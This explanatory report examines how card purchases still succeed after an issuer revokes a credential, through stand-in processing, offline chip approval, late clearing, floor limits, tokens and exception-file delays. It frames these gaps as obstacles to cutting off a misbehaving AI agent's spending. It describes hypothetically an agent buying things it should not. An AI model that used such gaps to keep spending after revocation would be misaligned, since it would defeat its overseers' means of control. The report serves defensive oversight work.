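# Offline authorization, stand-in processing and floor limits as gaps in payment credential revocation

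## How a card payment is approved and what revoking a credential changes

When a customer uses a payment card, the merchant hands over the goods because the issuer, the bank or firm that gave out the card, promises to pay. The issuer normally decides whether to make that promise for each purchase, and it can stop at any time, for example because the customer has reported a theft or the account has closed. A revocation is a decision that nobody should accept a credential any longer. The credential may be a card number, a chip card or anything else that identifies the account in a purchase. A suspension is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. A revocation takes effect within seconds on the issuer's own computer but can take longer elsewhere, and some purchases don't reach that computer before the customer leaves with the goods.

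This delay has always been a problem with stolen cards. It also matters for AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and pay for things on behalf of a person or firm. If an agent starts buying things it should not, an issuer, an AI company or a state may need to stop its spending quickly, and revoking its means of payment is an obvious way to try. How well that works depends on which purchases still go through after the revocation.

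### One purchase, from the till to the issuer

When someone buys a $60 pair of shoes with a card, the shop's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, the bank or processor that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer passes them to the network, a card scheme such as Visa or Mastercard that carries messages between acquirers and issuers and sets the rules for both. The network forwards the request to the issuer, whose computer checks that the card is valid and that the account is open and in good standing, with enough money or credit. The reply returns by the same route, and the request and reply together are called the authorization. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which summarizes a briefing Mastercard gave to Federal Reserve staff, cites the company's figure of 130 milliseconds for the network's average response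 time.

The shop has no contract with the issuer or with Mastercard. It deals with its acquirer, directly or through a middleman, and the acquirer is accountable to the network. So an issuer that wants shops to refuse a card generally has to rely on the replies it sends and the files the network keeps.

A chip card adds two proofs to this exchange, one for the issuer and one for the terminal. *SoK*, a survey of the protocol behind contactless chip payments (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), describes both. For the issuer, the chip computes a code from a secret key that only the chip and the issuer hold. The terminal can't check this code because it lacks the key, so it can only send it on. For the terminal, the chip can produce a digital signature, which the terminal can verify offline. A valid signature shows that the card is genuine, but not whether the issuer still wants it to work.

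At this point the shop has an approval but has not been paid. Clearing is the later message that presents the purchase to the issuer for payment, and settlement is the transfer of funds between the banks. In dual-message processing, authorization and clearing are separate messages. The shop's system stores approved purchases in a batch and submits them to the acquirer, typically at least once a day, though very small shops may do so less often. The acquirer then has its own period for entering them into the network's clearing system. The network sorts the records by issuer, calculates what each issuer owes and each acquirer is due, and settles the totals, in the United States generally from Monday to Friday. If the issuer approved the shoes on a Friday evening, the money may well move on Monday.

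Single-message processing combines authorization and clearing in one message, leaving only settlement. According to the Mastercard briefing, purchases with a PIN worked this way everywhere except in Europe, where all card purchases used two messages. Most card purchases in the United States also use two messages. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) reports that dual-message networks carried 71.4 percent of the 100.7 billion debit and prepaid card purchases in 2023. Credit card purchases, which that count excludes, also use two messages.

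When a payment uses separate messages for approval and presentment, there is an interval between them, often a day and sometimes several, in which the issuer may revoke the card. Single-message payments have no such interval. Revoking the card does not cancel an approval the issuer has already given. Herbst-Murphy explains that the issuer must honour the charge if the merchant and acquirer clear it within the network's time limits. If they clear it late, the issuer must honour it only if the account is still open and in good standing. A message called a reversal can cancel an approval, but Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) treat it as something the merchant or acquirer starts, for example when a technical fault prevents the sale.

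A purchase can be "authorized" in Visa's sense without the issuer having seen it. The glossary to Visa's core rules (Visa, 2024) defines authorization as approval by the issuer, by a processor or by "Stand-In Processing", in which the network answers in the issuer's place. The definition also includes approvals given offline.

### Where the status sits

At least five records can show whether a card is blocked, and each changes at its own time. A card can therefore be blocked in some records but not in others.

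The issuer's host, the computer that answers authorization requests, holds a record of the account. When a request reaches the host, this record determines whether the payment is approved, so a change to the record takes effect with the next purchase sent there for authorization.

The network keeps its own files for when the issuer does not answer. One of Visa's, the Visa Account Screen, lists account numbers that need special handling, including those that issuers have reported as lost, stolen, compromised or closed. Such a list is generally called an exception file, and the Czech Banking Association's *Exception file* describes Visa's version as card numbers for which the issuer has fixed the reply in advance. The network's file can change before the issuer's own record does. 5Point Credit Union's *Lost / Stolen Card (LSC) Reporting* describes a telephone service in which Visa's staff block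 a card on VisaNet, Visa's processing network, and then notify the issuer, so the network holds the newer status until the issuer acts on that notice.

A payment token can be revoked separately from the card it stands for. It is a substitute card number, usable only under set conditions, that the network maps to the real account. The card in a phone wallet is usually a token. Visa's documentation for its token service gives issuers one function to activate, suspend, resume or delete a token and another to change the card number behind it. Enfuce's *Token lifecycle management via API*, written for issuers that use the company's processing systems, explains that an issuer can change the status of one token without affecting the card or its other tokens. This makes it possible to cut off an agent and keep the owner's card working, but deleting one token may leave others active. Apple's security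 guide notes that when a user suspends a card in Apple Pay, the issuer or the network suspends it even if the phone is offline. Blocking a purchase therefore doesn't depend on the phone, provided that the purchase reaches the issuer or the network.

The chip on a plastic card is harder to reach. Visa provides for "Post-Issuance Updates", which let an issuer block an application already on the chip. But a plastic card has no connection of its own, so the command cannot reach it until someone uses the card at a terminal connected to the issuer. A thief, or anyone else who avoids such terminals, can delay the block for a long time.

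The last element is the merchant's stored record, the card details that a subscription service or web shop keeps for future charges. Merchants learn of changes through updater services. Visa runs one that passes on new card numbers, new expiry dates and notices of closed accounts, and American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* reports that participating merchants typically have to update their databases within a few days of receiving the information. These services exist mainly to keep payments going, which can work against a revocation. The article collects complaints from a handful of Chase customers who cancelled a card after fraud and then found new unauthorized charges on the replacement, in one case before it had arrived. These are anecdotes from Reddit and personal newsletters, and neither Visa nor the bank had commented. But the updater can, as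 the bank's support staff described, give the new number to a merchant that the customer was trying to get rid of. An issuer can send a "stop advice" to keep a particular merchant from getting updates, but it needs a separate stop payment order to block charges on details the merchant already has.

### Delivery, payment and loss

Saying that a purchase "still went through" after a revocation can mean that the customer got the goods, that the issuer paid the charge, or that someone is left with the loss once every dispute is over. The party left with the loss is not necessarily the one that paid first.

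Once a shop has handed over the goods, who bears the loss depends on how the payment was handled. If the shop hands over the $60 shoes while its connection is down and sends the request an hour later, the issuer can decline, leaving the shop short $60. If the network approved the purchase in the issuer's place, the loss can fall on the issuer, since Mastercard makes issuers liable for everything its stand-in service approves. Sources differ on offline chip approvals. Hofmeier and colleagues warn that a merchant who accepts a card offline risks a later decline, whereas Mastercard requires issuers to accept a chip purchase that the acquirer clears after an offline authorization.

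The division of losses also shifts over time. The Federal Reserve found that merchants bore 38.3 percent of fraud losses on debit cards from large US issuers in 2011 and 49.9 percent in 2023. Over the same years, the issuers' share fell from 59.8 to 28.3 percent and the cardholders' share rose from under 2 percent to 21.8 percent. These figures cover all debit card fraud, and revoked cards are presumably a small part of it. Liability rules do not describe what a revocation prevents, because a rule that moves a loss from issuer to merchant gives the merchant a reason to be more careful next time but does not undo the purchase already made.

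For someone trying to stop an AI agent, delivery matters most. Visa defines a dispute as a transaction that the issuer returns to the acquirer, which moves the money back. If the agent has rented a night's computing time or paid to have ten thousand messages sent, the dispute does not undo the computing or recall the messages. With physical goods that have not yet shipped, a call to the merchant may stop the delivery, which revoking the card cannot do.

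### Three kinds of revocation gap

A revocation gap is any path by which a purchase still succeeds after the issuer has revoked the credential used for it. Here, a purchase succeeds if the goods or services are delivered, regardless of who ends up paying. There are three kinds of gap, depending on what happened to the decision the issuer would normally make. In the first, someone approves the purchase without access to the credential's current status. In the second, someone approved the purchase before the revocation, and the system still honours that approval. In the third, the charge is submitted without any approval decision.

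| Path | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| Stand-in processing: the network or a processor answers because the issuer does not | Decision without the current status |
| Offline approval: the chip and the terminal approve with no message to the issuer | Decision without the current status |
| Deferred authorization (store-and-forward): goods first, request later | Decision without the current status |
| Preauthorization: approval of an estimated amount, with the final charge to follow | Decision before the revocation |
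| Late clearing: an approved purchase reaches the issuer after the revocation | Decision before the revocation |
| Floor limit: below a set amount the merchant need not request authorization | No decision |
| Charge cleared without any authorization | No decision |

Some of these classifications need explaining. In deferred authorization, the issuer does eventually decide using current information, but by then the merchant has already released the goods without knowing the issuer's answer. Floor limits are harder to classify because of chip cards. When a chip card is used below the limit, the chip and the terminal may run their own checks, and Visa expects the terminal to send some of these purchases online at random. Approval through the chip and terminal's own checks is offline approval, since they make a decision of sorts. The pure floor-limit case is the older one, in which the merchant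 simply accepts the card.

Network rules provide for the case in the last row, though it may look like an error. Visa's US rules have a category, the "Original Adjustment", for debit purchases with a PIN that a merchant completed and submitted without an authorization because its link to the processor was down.

The table excludes the replacement-card charges that American Banker describes. In those cases the old credential no longer works, but the merchant still has permission to charge and is charging a new, valid credential. These charges matter just as much to anyone trying to end a particular stream of spending, who should ask the issuer to stop the updates and block the merchant as well as cancel the number.

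This sorting matters because each kind of path needs a different repair. Fresher information helps where someone is deciding on old information. It does not help with an approval given before the revocation, because nobody will check the status again. In that case, the revocation would have to cancel the approval, or the approval would have to expire sooner. If a path involves no decision, someone has to start requiring one.

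### Why an offline terminal works from old information

Better engineering, such as a more capable chip or stronger cryptography, cannot remove the first kind of gap altogether for a terminal that keeps accepting payments while it is cut off from the issuer.

Suppose a terminal loses its connection at noon, the issuer revokes a card at one o'clock, and the customer presents it at two. The terminal has only the chip's signature, the amount, and any list of blocked cards it downloaded that morning. It would have the same information if the card had not been revoked, unless the issuer has since reached the chip through another terminal. Any rule the shop has programmed must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so no rule can accept every good card and still decline this one. The shop can fail closed, declining every card whose current status it cannot check, or fail open, approving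 at least some of them.

A shop or network can choose how old a terminal's copy of the revocation list may get. Suppose a revocation takes a time *d* to reach the list that terminals download, and a terminal stops selling offline once its copy is older than *A*. If a terminal accepts a revoked card offline, its copy must date from before the revocation reached the list, so the sale takes place less than *d* + *A* after the revocation. For example, if *d* is an hour and *A* is a day, terminals stop accepting the card offline within 25 hours of its revocation. A smaller *A* shortens the exposure but makes the shop stop offline sales sooner in an outage. At *A* = 0, the terminal sells only when connected. This assumes the list has room for every revoked card, which is a demanding requirement for a terminal.

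Under Mastercard's rules, if a purchase that qualifies for offline processing cannot go through offline, the terminal must send it online, and if that also fails, the merchant must decline it. The remaining gap in revocation is the purchases that the offline limits allow.

A live connection shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. Mastercard supports an account status inquiry, a zero-amount request that merchants can use to check with the issuer whether an account is open and active. The issuer has to answer accurately, and may have to pay fees if it declines the inquiry and then, within 24 hours, approves a purchase on the same account at the same merchant. But the account's status can change after the issuer answers. A merchant that checks in the morning and ships in the evening is relying on a status several hours old unless it checks again.

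When the issuer's host goes down, the network is in much the same position as an offline terminal. Its exception file is only as recent as the last update it received, so the file does not show cards the issuer revoked after that. Unlike an offline terminal, however, the network can still learn of a revocation by another route, such as a cardholder's call to Visa's staff.

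## Stand-in processing: when the network answers for the issuer

In stand-in processing, the card network approves or declines a transaction when the issuer can't. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* reports that the service is as old as VisaNet and that every issuer using VisaNet has it as a backup for maintenance and outages. The network decides from what it already holds, mainly preset limits, checks that the card is genuine, and the exception file. If an issuer revokes a card but the network doesn't receive notice, stand-in processing treats that card like any other.

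### From request to advice

Suppose the customer buying the $60 shoes pays with a Visa card. Visa forwards the request to the issuer, which under Visa's April 2024 rules has 10 seconds to answer a purchase request in most of the world and 5 seconds in Europe. (For cash machines, the limits are 25 seconds in most of the world and 5 in Europe.) If the issuer doesn't answer in time, Visa replies in its place. Outside Europe, the shop and its acquirer must wait at least 15 seconds before giving up, so Visa has about 5 seconds to return its reply. Mastercard keeps its time limits in technical manuals, but the sequence is the same. A request that times out goes to Mastercard's stand-in service or to another provider that the issuer has named.

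Visa can answer without waiting if it has already lost contact with the issuer. *Stand-in Details*, a list by the payment processor Fiserv of the codes that accompany replies, has separate codes for an issuer that is disconnected, an issuer that the network's switch has disconnected, a line that is down and a response that timed out. Another code covers an issuer that received the request and told Visa to decide.

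Some of the codes cover situations other than outages. Fiserv lists one for stand-in replies to purchases below a certain amount and one for recurring payments that Visa processes in stand-in. Visa can also answer for an issuer that responds too slowly. If the issuer's computer takes eleven seconds to decline a purchase in the United States, Visa may already have approved it. A charge on a revoked card can therefore go to stand-in even when the issuer is working normally, and this seems most likely for small or recurring charges.

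The stand-in service then checks the credential. Mastercard requires issuers to have the service verify the security code on a magnetic stripe, the changing code that some contactless cards produce, and, for many online purchases, a value showing that the cardholder was authenticated. For chip cards, the service must also check the code that the chip computes for the issuer, so the issuer must first give Mastercard the secret key or some equivalent.

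These tests catch counterfeits, but a stolen card is genuine, so it passes the tests that check the card itself. An AI agent using a credential that the owner gave it would also pass, because the credential is genuine. The remaining checks are the spending limits and the exception file.

If Visa approves the purchase, it creates an authorization code, which the acquirer must pass to the shop. The shop can treat this approval like one from the issuer, and it hands over the shoes.

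The issuer learns of a stand-in decision after the network has made it, through a message called an advice. Mastercard's *Customer Interface Specification* (2013), an older manual of message formats, lists an "authorization advice" that Mastercard's own system generates, a queue that stores such messages, and a procedure for guaranteed delivery. An issuer that reconnects and finds a stand-in approval on a revoked card can correct its records and call the merchant, but it can't get the goods back by declining the advice.

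### When a processor stands in

Many issuers don't run their own authorization computers. Visa's rules let an issuer provide authorization directly, through another processor, or through Visa. If the processor answers while the issuer's own systems are down, the network may receive an ordinary reply and not need to use its own stand-in service. Mastercard's codes, as Fiserv lists them, distinguish between responses from the Stand-In System and responses that came by an alternate route to the issuer's host.

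Whether a stand-in processor can enforce a revocation depends on which records it can read. A processor that keeps the issuer's card records can still decline a blocked card if only the bank's balance system has failed, although it has to guess whether the account has enough money. A processor that works from a copy can miss anything that changed after the last update. An issuer that relies on a processor therefore needs to find out whether it keeps the card records or works from a copy.

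Mastercard requires all issuers of Mastercard-branded cards to use its stand-in service. For Maestro and Cirrus, two of its other brands, an issuer may use a processor's alternative only if it started doing so before 1 December 2003 and the alternative meets Mastercard's performance standards.

### Limits, liability and the right to refuse

Rule 2.2.2 in the June 2025 edition of Mastercard's rules requires issuers to use the stand-in service and to set its limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. It also makes them liable for every purchase the service approves, whether or not anyone validated a PIN. Regional chapters modify parts of the rule.

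Mastercard's default daily amounts for stand-in approvals are minimums. An issuer may set a higher amount, but it may not set a lower one for a card program out of concern about revoked cards. The amounts vary by program, and Mastercard publishes them in a separate form. As Nilson Report describes it, Visa gives issuers more control, letting them create their own parameters from factors such as the number of transactions.

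A daily limit caps how much can be spent each day on a revoked card that stand-in processing fails to recognize as revoked, but it doesn't restrict what the money buys. An agent that needs only a few dollars of computing time could stay well below any limit designed for a family's shopping.

The Mastercard rule lets an issuer fail closed in two situations. It may use a blocking service to decline all stand-in requests for inactive BINs, the opening digits of card numbers that identify an issuer and its product, and it may block stand-in where regulation prohibits it. Read literally, neither exception covers a range of active cards that the issuer would prefer not to trust during an outage. Mastercard has more discretion. If fraud is detected on a range of card numbers, it may choose to decline some or all stand-in requests for that range.

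The performance standards also favour approval. For Maestro purchases and cash machine withdrawals, Mastercard treats an issuer as substandard if its failure rate is above 2 percent for two consecutive months, with a second level at 3 percent. The failure rate is the share of transactions declined because the issuer was unavailable, malfunctioned or timed out. A stand-in approval doesn't count as a failure, even if the issuer would have refused the purchase. Missing the standards can cost an issuer $15,000 for each of the first two occurrences and $20,000 for each later one within a year.

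The issuer is liable for purchases the network approves on its behalf, so it has a financial reason to tell the network promptly about revoked cards. But that reason is proportional to the money at risk. If an owner revokes an agent's card because of what the agent is doing with its purchases, the harm may be far larger than the charge, and liability gives the issuer no extra reason to hurry.

### How a revocation reaches the exception file

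For an ordinary card number, stand-in can act on a revocation only if somebody has entered it in the exception file.

Visa requires issuers to add an account to the Visa Account Screen, its exception file, when someone reports the card lost, stolen or counterfeit, or when authorization must always be denied. Visa's staff can also block a card after a telephone call, as in the earlier example of 5Point Credit Union. Mastercard's 2013 manual lists a file update request that the issuer sends and a response to it. An issuer's computer can therefore update the file automatically, presumably in seconds, if it is programmed to send the request whenever a card's status changes.

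A revocation can get lost at that last condition. Visa's rule on updating the Account Screen sets no deadline, so an issuer could send each change at once or send the day's changes together at night. A customer who has just blocked a card in a banking app can't see which. The rule also doesn't state how long an entry lasts. If an entry lapses before the card expires, stand-in processing can approve the card again even though nobody has lifted the revocation. Keeping the entry until the card's expiry date has passed prevents this.

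Visa's list of mandatory entries clearly covers lost cards and accounts that must "always" be denied. It is least clear about temporary blocks. When an owner freezes a card for the weekend, the issuer expects to approve it again on Monday, and could reasonably read the rule as excluding freezes.

Visa also distinguishes frozen cards from cancelled ones in its response codes. *January 2023* (2023), a set of release notes from SoFi Tech Solutions, which processes cards for issuers, reports that Visa asked issuers to answer with code 46, "closed account", for cancelled, lost and stolen cards and with code 78 for frozen ones. Under Visa's April 2024 rules, a merchant must never resubmit a charge after a 46, but may try again up to 15 times in 30 days after a 78. Retrying is sensible for a subscription, because the customer may unfreeze the card. But if a retry happens during an outage and the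 freeze is recorded only on the issuer's host, stand-in may approve a charge that the issuer has already declined. The issuer could prevent this by adding suspensions to the exception file, but it would have to remove each entry promptly when the suspension ends, or stand-in would decline a good card.

The file can also work against a revocation. Visa requires entries for accounts whose purchases the network must always approve, and its glossary mentions VIP accounts that need a higher level of approvals during stand-in. If the issuer revokes such an account on its host but forgets to remove the old entry, the network still has an instruction to approve.

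Stand-in processing recognizes a revoked card if the network's file has a current entry for it, and usually can't otherwise. A card that the issuer blocked only on its own host can pass every authenticity check and be approved up to the stand-in limits. The network's file is separate from merchants' own lists of blocked cards, because the network can consult it without sending it to any shop.

### Payment tokens

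Tokens should be easier to stop, because the network must find the real card number behind a token before it can send the purchase to the issuer or apply the account's limits in stand-in. Issuers organize their accounts by that number. The network could naturally check the token's status during the same lookup.

The documents support parts of this account. Mastercard's 2013 list of changes includes a new advice code for telling the issuer about a rejection caused by an invalid link between a device's account number and the real account number. The network makes such a rejection using its own records. Fiserv's list of Visa codes includes one for telling an issuer that a token's status has changed, so Visa's side tracks that status too.

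A close parallel in business payments is the commercial virtual card, where thousands of substitute numbers lead to one main account. Checkout.com's *Expansion to online refund decline codes* describes Visa itself returning the decline when one of these numbers is suspended or deactivated. If Visa can do this without asking the issuer, an outage at the issuer shouldn't prevent the decline.

For tokens in general, Yemi-Olatunji (2026) tells merchants in *Visa response code reclassification* that a purchase attempt on a token the issuer has deleted will be declined and that retries will never succeed. The notice doesn't mention stand-in, however, and none of these documents gives the order of the checks during an outage. A deleted token most likely fails before stand-in can approve it, and a suspended one probably does too. An issuer offering tokens to agents should test both with its connection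 to the network switched off.

This protection covers only status changes made at the network. If the issuer blocks the main card on its own host but leaves the agent's token active, the token still maps to a card number. Unless that number is in the exception file, stand-in processing cannot detect the block. An issuer that blocks a card therefore also has to suspend the card's tokens at the network.

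### Predicting what the issuer would have done

Visa added a machine-learning model to stand-in processing in October 2020 for a commercial reason. According to *Smarter STIP*, Visa's own account of the model, issuers approved 93 percent of requests on average when they were available, while traditional stand-in approved 67 percent. The old rules treated all cards with the same opening digits alike, whatever their history, and issuers set those rules cautiously because they would be unavailable when the rules applied.

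Smarter STIP tries to predict the issuer's answer. Visa's engineers trained it on billions of transactions from a six-month period, mostly purchases that issuers had answered themselves, because stand-in purchases have no issuer decision to learn from. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes all the transactions on an account in order, as one sequence, and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. It has 2.9 million parameters, and there are separate versions for six regions.

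Visa stresses that its model is meant to reproduce issuers' ordinary refusals, not just detect fraud. Most refusals are for reasons such as a low balance or a limit on activity. The model matched issuers' decisions more than 95 percent of the time. During an outage at a European bank, approvals rose by more than 30 percent for card-not-present purchases and by 20 percent for in-person purchases.

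A match rate of 95 percent is weak evidence about how the model handles revoked cards. Issuers approve 93 percent of requests, so a program that approved everything would match them about 93 percent of the time. If one request in a thousand came from a card revoked too recently for the revocation to show in the card's history, the model could approve all of those requests and its match rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

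If an issuer revokes an account with a good history at 11:50 and goes offline at noon, the model will probably approve the next purchase. Like the offline terminal, it has the same information as it would if nobody had revoked the account, and a larger model or a longer history wouldn't change that.

If a purchase is declined between the revocation and the outage, the model might predict another decline. This depends on how quickly a decline enters the account's history. Visa's article doesn't give that delay, though it mentions an ability to deploy models that use live data.

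An agent's account could easily look normal right up to its revocation, because the owner might cut the agent off for something it did on a computer system even though its purchases hadn't changed. In that case, Smarter STIP makes an unlisted revocation less effective than the old rules did, because it is designed to restore approvals to customers with good histories.

An entry in the exception file should take precedence over any prediction. Under Visa's rules, however, an issuer's Smarter STIP parameters prevail when they conflict with its other stand-in parameters, and it is unclear whether this lets a prediction override a stolen-card entry. That would be strange, and the rule may well concern only general settings such as limits, but issuers should still ask Visa to confirm this.

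Visa's April 2024 rules still listed Smarter STIP as a service that issuers could join. Mastercard's current page for its stand-in service advertises a similar feature, Dynamic Decisioning, which uses AI and more than 200 variables. Issuers can also share a spending limit for each card and prepare different settings for planned maintenance and for events such as cyberattacks. A limit for each card could reduce how much can be spent on a revoked card but, as with the exception file, the issuer must send the update before the network has to stand in.

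SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates* describes another Mastercard fallback, X-Code Processing, which approves or declines a transaction when neither the issuer nor stand-in can. From 2 June 2026 it also covers purchases made with Mastercard's tokens, including those in Apple Pay and Google Pay. The notice presents this as a gain for continuity but doesn't list the status checks that X-Code applies, so it is unclear whether a revocation that works in ordinary stand-in also works there.

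### How often issuers are unreachable

Visa estimated the market for Smarter STIP at 101 million outage transactions a year. That is about a thousandth of the debit and prepaid purchases the Federal Reserve counted in the United States alone in 2023. The figures cover different years and different cards, so the comparison is rough, but a purchase chosen at random seems unlikely to be affected by an outage.

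The average hides how outages happen. For a few hours almost every request to one issuer goes to stand-in, and then almost none do. Visa gives two examples from early 2019, which it picked because their effects were large:

| Outage | Length | What stand-in did |
|---|---|---|
| A large processor based in Canada, 15 February 2019 | 8 hours | Declined all 600,000 transactions |
| One of Latin America's largest banks, 17 January 2019 | 3 hours | Declined 200,000 transactions and approved 49 percent |

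In the Canadian case, stand-in processing failed closed and refused every purchase, 75,000 an hour, so no revoked card got through. In the Latin American case, about half of the purchases went through, and only an exception file entry or a strict limit would have stopped a revoked card.

Mastercard's performance standard gives some idea of how much issuer downtime a network will tolerate. If an issuer failed completely for part of a 30-day month and purchases arrived evenly, a failure rate of 2 percent would mean about 14 hours of declined purchases. This is the tolerated level, not a measure of actual downtime, and the standard applies only to Maestro purchases and cash withdrawals. An issuer could be unreachable for longer and still meet the standard if stand-in processing approved many of the requests.

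Neither set of figures shows how long a typical outage lasts, and Visa's are several years old. The average may not be the most useful number for someone planning to stop an agent, because a cyberattack or a failure at a large processor could cut off many issuers just when people most need to revoke credentials.

### A card blocked ten minutes before an outage

Suppose an issuer blocks a card at 11:50, and the issuer's host is down from noon to 14:00. The card has a good history and a genuine chip, and the issuer's daily stand-in limit is, say, $500.

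If the issuer's system sent an entry to the exception file when it blocked the card, the network has had ten minutes to record it by 12:30, when someone tries to spend $60. The network can't reach the issuer, but it finds the entry and declines the purchase, as the issuer would have done.

If there is no entry, the network's checks show a genuine card, a normal history and a purchase well below the limit, so it will probably approve. It may also approve further purchases until the total reaches $500. Under Mastercard's rule, the issuer bears that loss. At 14:00 the host comes back online and declines the next request, and the issuer learns from the advice messages what happened in the meantime.

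An entry can also reach the network's file late. If it arrives *u* minutes after the block, stand-in can approve the card for *u* − 10 minutes of the outage, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 120.

| Time from block to file entry | Part of the outage in which stand-in can approve the card |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | None |
| 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| Overnight, or no entry at all | The full 2 hours |

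The one-hour case assumes that the update can still reach the network during the outage. If it uses the same failed connection as the authorization requests, it will be delayed until 14:00 and the card will stay exposed for the full two hours. The issuer can avoid this by telephoning the network's staff or by sending file updates over a separate connection, which it has to set up in advance.

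## Floor limits and lists of blocked cards

A floor limit is the amount below which a merchant may accept a card without requesting authorization. The purchase can then go straight from the till to clearing, whereas in stand-in processing the network receives the request and can look up the card before responding. Below the limit, the merchant relies on the amount being small and, in some periods and places, on a list of blocked cards.

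Networks have cut floor limits to zero in many places, so every purchase there needs an authorization request. It's hard to say exactly where higher limits remain, because Visa doesn't publish the amounts and people mistake several other limits for floor limits.

### Four amounts that look alike

| Amount | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor limit | One purchase at one merchant | The merchant must request authorization |
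| Contactless PIN limit | One tap of a card | The customer must enter a PIN or otherwise prove who they are |
| The chip's offline spending limit | A running total on one card | The next purchase must go online |
| A merchant's outage cap | Sales while the merchant's connection is down | The merchant refuses the sale |

The contactless PIN limit causes the most confusion, because a customer who taps without a PIN may assume that nobody has checked the card. This limit is independent of the floor limit. Visa requires most contactless readers to have separate settings for the floor limit and the amount above which the customer needs verification. In the United Kingdom, the floor limit for contactless purchases is £0 for Visa, Mastercard and Maestro, according to undated documentation from NMI, a payment gateway whose software connects merchants to acquirers. The terminal should therefore request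 authorization even for a £4 coffee, and the issuer can decline the purchase if it revoked the card that morning.

The chip's offline limit applies to a card's total spending across shops, while a floor limit applies to each purchase separately. Visa publishes offline limits for eight Asia-Pacific markets, including 200 Singapore dollars, 1,000 Hong Kong dollars and 50,000 yen. These cap the total value of consecutive domestic contactless purchases that a card can make offline. Once the total exceeds the cap, the issuer must ensure that the purchase goes online.

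A merchant sets its own outage cap based on how much it is willing to lose. It must still request authorization once the connection returns, which is never required for sales below a floor limit.

### From printed bulletins to electronic lists

Before shops had electronic terminals, clerks had to telephone for approval. Calls were too slow and expensive for small sales, so networks let merchants skip them below the floor limit. For those sales, the clerk checked the card number against a printed bulletin of lost and stolen cards. Later, processors sent out the lists as electronic files that a till or terminal could check automatically. Cheap data connections eventually made it practical to ask the issuer about nearly every purchase, which removed most of the reason for floor limits.

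Visa's list of blocked cards was the Card Recovery Bulletin. Until 12 April 2024, Visa required merchants to check it for any sale below the floor limit, except at a terminal that could read chips. A merchant that found the card's number in the bulletin had to refuse the sale and try to recover the card "by reasonable, peaceful means". Visa could also block a whole range of card numbers without listing each one in the bulletin.

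The United States also had a National Card Recovery File. Visa defined it as a weekly file of all account numbers on its exception file with a "pickup" response, meaning that the merchant should keep the card. Visa's current rules associate that response with lost, stolen, fraudulent or closed cards. A card frozen by its owner would presumably have carried an ordinary decline instead, and so would never have appeared in the weekly file.

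A blocked card also had to wait for the next issue. If a list comes out every *T* days and takes *p* days to reach the shop, a newly blocked card stays off the shop's copy for between *p* and *p* + *T* days. If issuers block cards at an even rate through the week, the average is *p* + *T*/2. The delivery times below are only illustrations:

| List | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, three days to print and deliver | 10 days | 6.5 days |
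| Weekly, delivered electronically at once | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Daily, delivered electronically at once | 1 day | 12 hours |

All three rows assume that the issuer lists the card immediately and that the shop uses each new list as soon as it arrives. A shop that kept using last week's bulletin would add another week to the delay. Sending the same weekly list electronically saves only the delivery time, so most of the improvement comes from issuing it more often.

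Visa had a separate bulletin for each of its regions, and the bulletin for a shop's own region was the one that applied. If a stolen card was listed only in the issuer's home region, a shop in another region could check its bulletin properly and still accept the card.

### Liability for a listed card

Visa used to divide the loss according to whether the merchant could have found the card on the list. An issuer could dispute a sale if the amount was below the floor limit, the merchant had not obtained authorization, and the card number was listed in the relevant regional bulletin on the day of the sale. Before the bulletin's effective date, the issuer generally bore the loss, since the merchant had no way to know about the revocation. From that date the acquirer bore it, though acquirers can usually recover such losses from the merchant under their contract.

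The dispute rules favoured merchants in some cases. For a hotel stay with several authorizations, the acquirer could defeat the dispute by showing that the card number was not on the bulletin at check-in, even if it was added the next day. Car rentals and cruises had similar protection. The dispute also didn't cover contactless-only terminals, or chip terminals that qualified for Visa's rules that shifted fraud losses towards whichever side had not adopted chips, so by the end the bulletin mattered mainly at shops with older equipment.

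On 12 April 2024, Visa ended both the duty to check the bulletin and the dispute right. From the next day, merchants had to refuse a card if they received a pickup response or had reasonable grounds to think it was counterfeit, fraudulent or stolen. Visa also told them not to try to recover cards from customers face to face.

One US provision has no end date. It allows banks, processors and merchants to use the National Card Recovery File only as the bulletin's user guide specifies, but it never required anyone to check the file. The provision seems to be a leftover, since Visa's definition of the file expired with the other bulletin rules.

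Retiring the bulletin makes sense if every merchant asks for authorization, because a live answer is better than a weekly list. But a merchant that still has a floor limit above zero no longer has a Visa bulletin to consult and no longer risks a dispute for accepting a listed card. Unless its acquirer supplies a list, revoking a card has less effect on the merchant's sales below that limit than it did in 2023.

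### Where floor limits remain

Visa's April 2024 rules still let a merchant complete a sale without approval if the amount is below "an applicable Floor Limit". The public edition gives only "Section X" as the reference for the amounts. Visa says on its website that it omits proprietary information and some security details from the published rules. The omission is defensible because a published limit would help thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from compiling a list of floor limits by country from the rulebook.

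The European acquirer Nets tells merchants in *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023, updated May 2026) that Visa requires a zero floor limit wherever they accept its cards. The change took effect on 18 October 2019, and Nets takes it to mean that offline Visa transactions are not allowed. But Nets also honours any special agreements it has with merchants about this, so some of its own customers may be exempt.

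Nets' description may also be too broad to apply worldwide. Visa listed "Floor Limits Changes" in Nigeria as taking effect in April 2024, more than four years after the date Nets gives. The public rules don't print the new amount, so the change may have been a cut to zero. Either way, Nigeria seems to have had a nonzero floor limit after Nets' date.

| Place or sector | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
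| United Kingdom, contactless | £0 for Visa, Mastercard and Maestro | NMI |
| United Kingdom, inserted cards | Offline authorization possible, depending on the acquirer | NMI |
| Nets' merchants, Visa cards | Zero since October 2019, apart from special agreements | Nets |
| Nigeria, Visa cards | Changed in April 2024, amount not public | Visa |
| Sales on board aircraft, ships, trains and buses | Authorization within 24 hours of reaching the final destination | Visa |
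| Mass transit | Travel may begin before approval, under special rules | Visa |

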